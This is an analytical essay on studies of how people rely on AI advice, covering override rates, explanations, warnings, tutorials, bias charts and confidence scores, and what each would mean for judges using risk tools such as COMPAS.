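Most remedies that researchers have tested change how often people follow a tool, but not how well they tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. The two effects are easy to confuse because people who simply follow an accurate tool more often also make more correct decisions. Nearly all the evidence comes from lay people, usually in a single online session.

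### Counting good and bad overrides

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none did it for a living. Each person judged 16 cars from photographs and specifications, with advice from a language model. The advice was right for 75% of the cars, according to three experts.

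Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. The advice was right in 20.8% of all trials and wrong in the other 9.7%. Because there were only two possible answers, overriding right advice always led to a wrong answer, and overriding wrong advice always led to a right one. Their final accuracy was therefore:

75% − 20.8% + 9.7% = 63.9%

They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted everything.

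Participants had some ability to spot bad advice, since they overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Someone who overrode the same amount of advice at random would have been right about 60% of the time. But overriding yes-or-no advice helps only if the advice is more likely to be wrong than right, and the advice people overrode was right about two thirds of the time.

The override rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how accurate people's decisions are. With the same number of overrides, participants could have been right anywhere from 44.5% to 94.5% of the time, depending on which outputs they overrode. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) show that if a tool is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy could be anything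 from 33% to 100%. This matters in practice, because the few bail judges who outperformed the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode it about as often as the rest.

### Does it help to see more of the tool's reasoning?

Mishra and colleagues compared four versions of the advice. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. The other three groups also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, a written explanation, or both.

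| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 65% | 67% |

People who saw more information followed both right and wrong advice more often. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, stayed between about 8 and 13 percentage points. Accuracy was five points higher with the fullest version than with the plainest, but only because the model was usually right. If it had been right 25% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about four points. This could happen to a police force that mostly searches for people who aren't in its database.

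Mishra and colleagues do not conclude that the explanations helped people tell the model's right advice from its wrong advice. The explanations raised accuracy, and people who saw them caught about as many of the model's errors as people who didn't. But people who saw explanations also followed the model's advice more often, and that increase did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

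Seeing the separate verdicts influenced people only when the verdicts agreed with each other. In those trials, it raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 38% to 25%. Participants seem to have taken agreement as a sign that the advice was right. It wasn't one, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Disagreement wasn't a sign of error in this experiment either, so the results can't show whether people would use disagreement to spot errors when it is one.

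Jakubik and colleagues found a similar problem in a pilot study of loan decisions with 121 lay people. Participants who saw the profit or loss that the system predicted for each choice tended to follow its recommendations more, especially the wrong ones.

### Does a written warning help?

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but required a written warning in the report that contains them. The warning must tell the judge that:

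- the developer keeps the method for calculating scores secret
- nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin
- some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- someone must keep checking and adjusting the tool as the population changes

The court expected the warning to help judges decide how much weight a COMPAS score deserves. But the warning contains no error rate, and most of it applies equally to every score. A judge who took it seriously would have reason to rely less on COMPAS in general, but little idea of which scores to doubt.

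*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warning on 878 lay people in the United States who had served as jurors or had similar jury experience. The study used 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Max Planck Law's summary of the results reports that the warning changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions on bail. Participants did not get better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the warning in plain language and adding that the tool's accuracy was low made essentially no difference. Participants' estimates may have changed too little to cross their threshold for a different decision, much as Rechkemmer and Yin suggested for confidence scores.

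The researchers got people to follow the tool less by combining strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. However, people then became less likely to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth. An agency that judged the warning by whether it made people more sceptical would have counted this as a success.

Warnings may work better when they concern a specific kind of mistake. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced how much people picked up an AI system's biases. A biased system repeats the same kind of mistake, which people may recognise more easily if they know about the bias. This explanation is speculative, and the medical task differed from bail decisions in other ways.

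The Wisconsin experiment is also an imperfect test of the court's rule. The rule is about sentencing, not bail, and is meant for judges, who know the law and have more information about the defendant than the participants had. But a judge who sees the same paragraph in every report may soon stop reading it.

### Does it help to practise on the tool's mistakes?

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to make people more critical of a tool by having them look for its errors. In the experiment, 234 crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The tool's advice was right for eight out of ten reviews and came with highlights showing which words had influenced it. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did an exercise in which they checked the advice and highlights on eight other reviews and then learned what they had missed. The rest judged those eight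 reviews as usual.

The table shows how people who did the exercise performed before and after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the tool when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the tool was wrong | 64% | 61% |

People kept slightly fewer of their own right answers, so the exercise does not seem to have helped them recognise bad advice. If they had merely become more sceptical, they should have kept more.

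The exercise's design may have made participants distrust the tool too much. The tool was wrong on half of the reviews in the exercise but only a fifth of the others, and participants received no other feedback on its accuracy. They already thought it was right on only about six reviews in ten. Fatigue may also explain some of the decline, because sessions lasted 51 minutes on average. The change from one set to the other did not differ significantly between people who did the exercise and people who didn't.

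### Does it help people to know how good they are?

To decide whether to override a tool, people have to estimate their own accuracy as well as the tool's. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested a short tutorial meant to correct people's view of their own ability. Their 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions with advice that was right two thirds of the time. In the tutorial, people answered four difficult questions, then saw the correct answers and an explanation of why their wrong choices were wrong.

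People who overestimated their own performance relied less on a tool's advice than people who judged themselves accurately. A tutorial made self-assessments more accurate, and those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the advice more appropriately. But those who had underestimated themselves did worse afterwards, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that people who had underestimated themselves felt superior to the AI once they learned how good they were. This would make sense if they had also underestimated the AI. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time but believes it is 40%, and a tool is right 67% of the time but the person believes it is 50%. This person rightly prefers the tool, because the two mistakes cancel out. Correcting only the first mistake would make the person prefer their own answers. A court that trains judges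 to assess themselves should therefore also show them how accurate the tool is.

Part of this pattern could appear without any tutorial. Each set had only six questions, so someone who was unlucky on the first set could look like an overestimator and then do better on the next, while someone who was lucky could look like an underestimator and then do worse.

### Does it help to show that a tool may be biased?

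Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 lay people in the United States to decide whether to grant parole. Each person made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. The order of the conditions varied. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts, and the recommendations were right exactly half the time.

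Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. Judging from their accuracy and how often they agreed with the AI, they followed 68% of right recommendations and 49% of wrong ones without the chart, and 66% and 47% with it. Their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones therefore hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had balanced the charts so that they gave no clue about which recommendations were right.

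One result seems to point the other way. The average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 63% with the chart. But the 45% is an average of individual participants' rates, and people who denied parole to very few candidates may have pulled it down. More than half of all the denials people made alone must have been correct, because half of the candidates reoffended and people working alone were right 60% of the time overall.

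The main claim is that the charts made decisions fairer. The researchers measured the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black candidates and on white candidates, whichever group it favoured. The average gap fell from 27 percentage points when participants decided alone to 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts. However, chance produces larger gaps when each person makes fewer decisions. Someone who was right 60% of the time for both groups would, through luck alone, show an average gap of about 27 points with four candidates of each race, 19 with eight and 14 with 16. These are close to the gaps the researchers found.

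Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers of decisions did not significantly affect the results. That finding is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The study is therefore weak evidence that the charts reduced bias, and a better test would give people the same number of decisions in each condition. Participants also rated the system less usable with the charts (65 out of 100) than without them (73).

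### What kind of information could help?

To tell a tool's right outputs from its wrong ones, people need information that differs between the two. Mishra and colleagues note that the interventions that improved this ability conveyed how likely the advice was to be correct, how uncertain the system was, or where it tended to be accurate. A general warning doesn't provide such information, and neither does an AI devil's advocate that objects to every prediction.

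An invented example shows how displaying uncertainty could help. A tool is right on 75 of 100 cases. It marks 60 outputs as confident, of which 55 are right, and 40 as doubtful, of which 20 are right. A user accepts the confident outputs and decides the doubtful cases alone. If the user is right on 60% of the doubtful cases, the total is 55 + 24, or 79 correct decisions, compared with 75 from accepting every output. If the user is right on only 45%, the total is 73, and accepting every output would have been better. The marks help only if they identify the weaker outputs and the user does better than the tool on those cases.

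Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, propose a tool that gives advice only when it is likely to help the user. This could stop users from abandoning good judgements for bad advice. But in court, a judge might take a missing score as a sign that the defendant is low risk, so someone would have to explain what a missing score means.

A simpler approach is to tell people where a tool is weak. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He et al., a brief lesson on how a model's performance can vary between kinds of data made people rely on the model less for cases unlike those it had learned from. If a police force has tested which kinds of photograph its face search software handles badly, it could similarly tell its officers.

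People can also check an output against evidence that the tool did not use, as the child-welfare staff and the best bail judges seem to have done. They are among the few professionals who had some success at telling good outputs from bad ones, and they did so without any special display.

### What would suit a judge?

Few of these remedies have any evidence from judges. The closest test, of counterfactual explanations, went badly because the judges mistook them for new facts about the defendant. The remedies also differ in what a court would have to provide:

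| Remedy | Tested on | What a court would need |
|---|---|---|
| Written warning | Lay people with jury experience | Only the text |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | Used-car buyers | A tool that can produce them |
| Practice in finding the tool's errors | Crowdworkers | Past cases with known outcomes |
| Tutorial on one's own ability | People answering logic questions | The judge's answers on past cases |
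| Chart of the tool's bias | Lay people making parole decisions | Local error rates for each group |
| Confidence score for each output | Crowdworkers | Local outcomes to check the scores against |

A warning or display appears each time the judge uses the tool, but the judge has to remember training. The car, hotel, logic and parole experiments all measured effects within one session, so they can't show whether people would remember a lesson months later.

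Judges also have little chance to learn from experience. A researcher who studied recidivism predictions told Yale Scientific that judges making bail decisions don't find out for two years whether a defendant reoffends, and more often than not never find out. The researcher's study, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that people fell particularly far behind algorithms when they did not get immediate feedback.

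Suppose a judge overrides 40 recommendations in a year and learns the outcome in ten of those cases. If five of those ten overrides were right, the judge's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The judge would also have released the person in all ten cases.

Faster feedback might not be enough either. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, lay people making bail decisions did not use a tool's advice more when they learned the outcome after each case. In Green and Chen's experiment, such feedback made predictions worse.

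A court could instead have judges practise on closed cases and then show them their results for a whole batch, including how often their overrides were right. The batch would need the same share of tool errors as the court's real cases, so that judges did not learn to distrust the tool too much. It would still cover only defendants whom a court had released. Nobody in these studies has tried this with judges, but it would at least measure whether they can spot the tool's mistakes, which a count of overrides does not.
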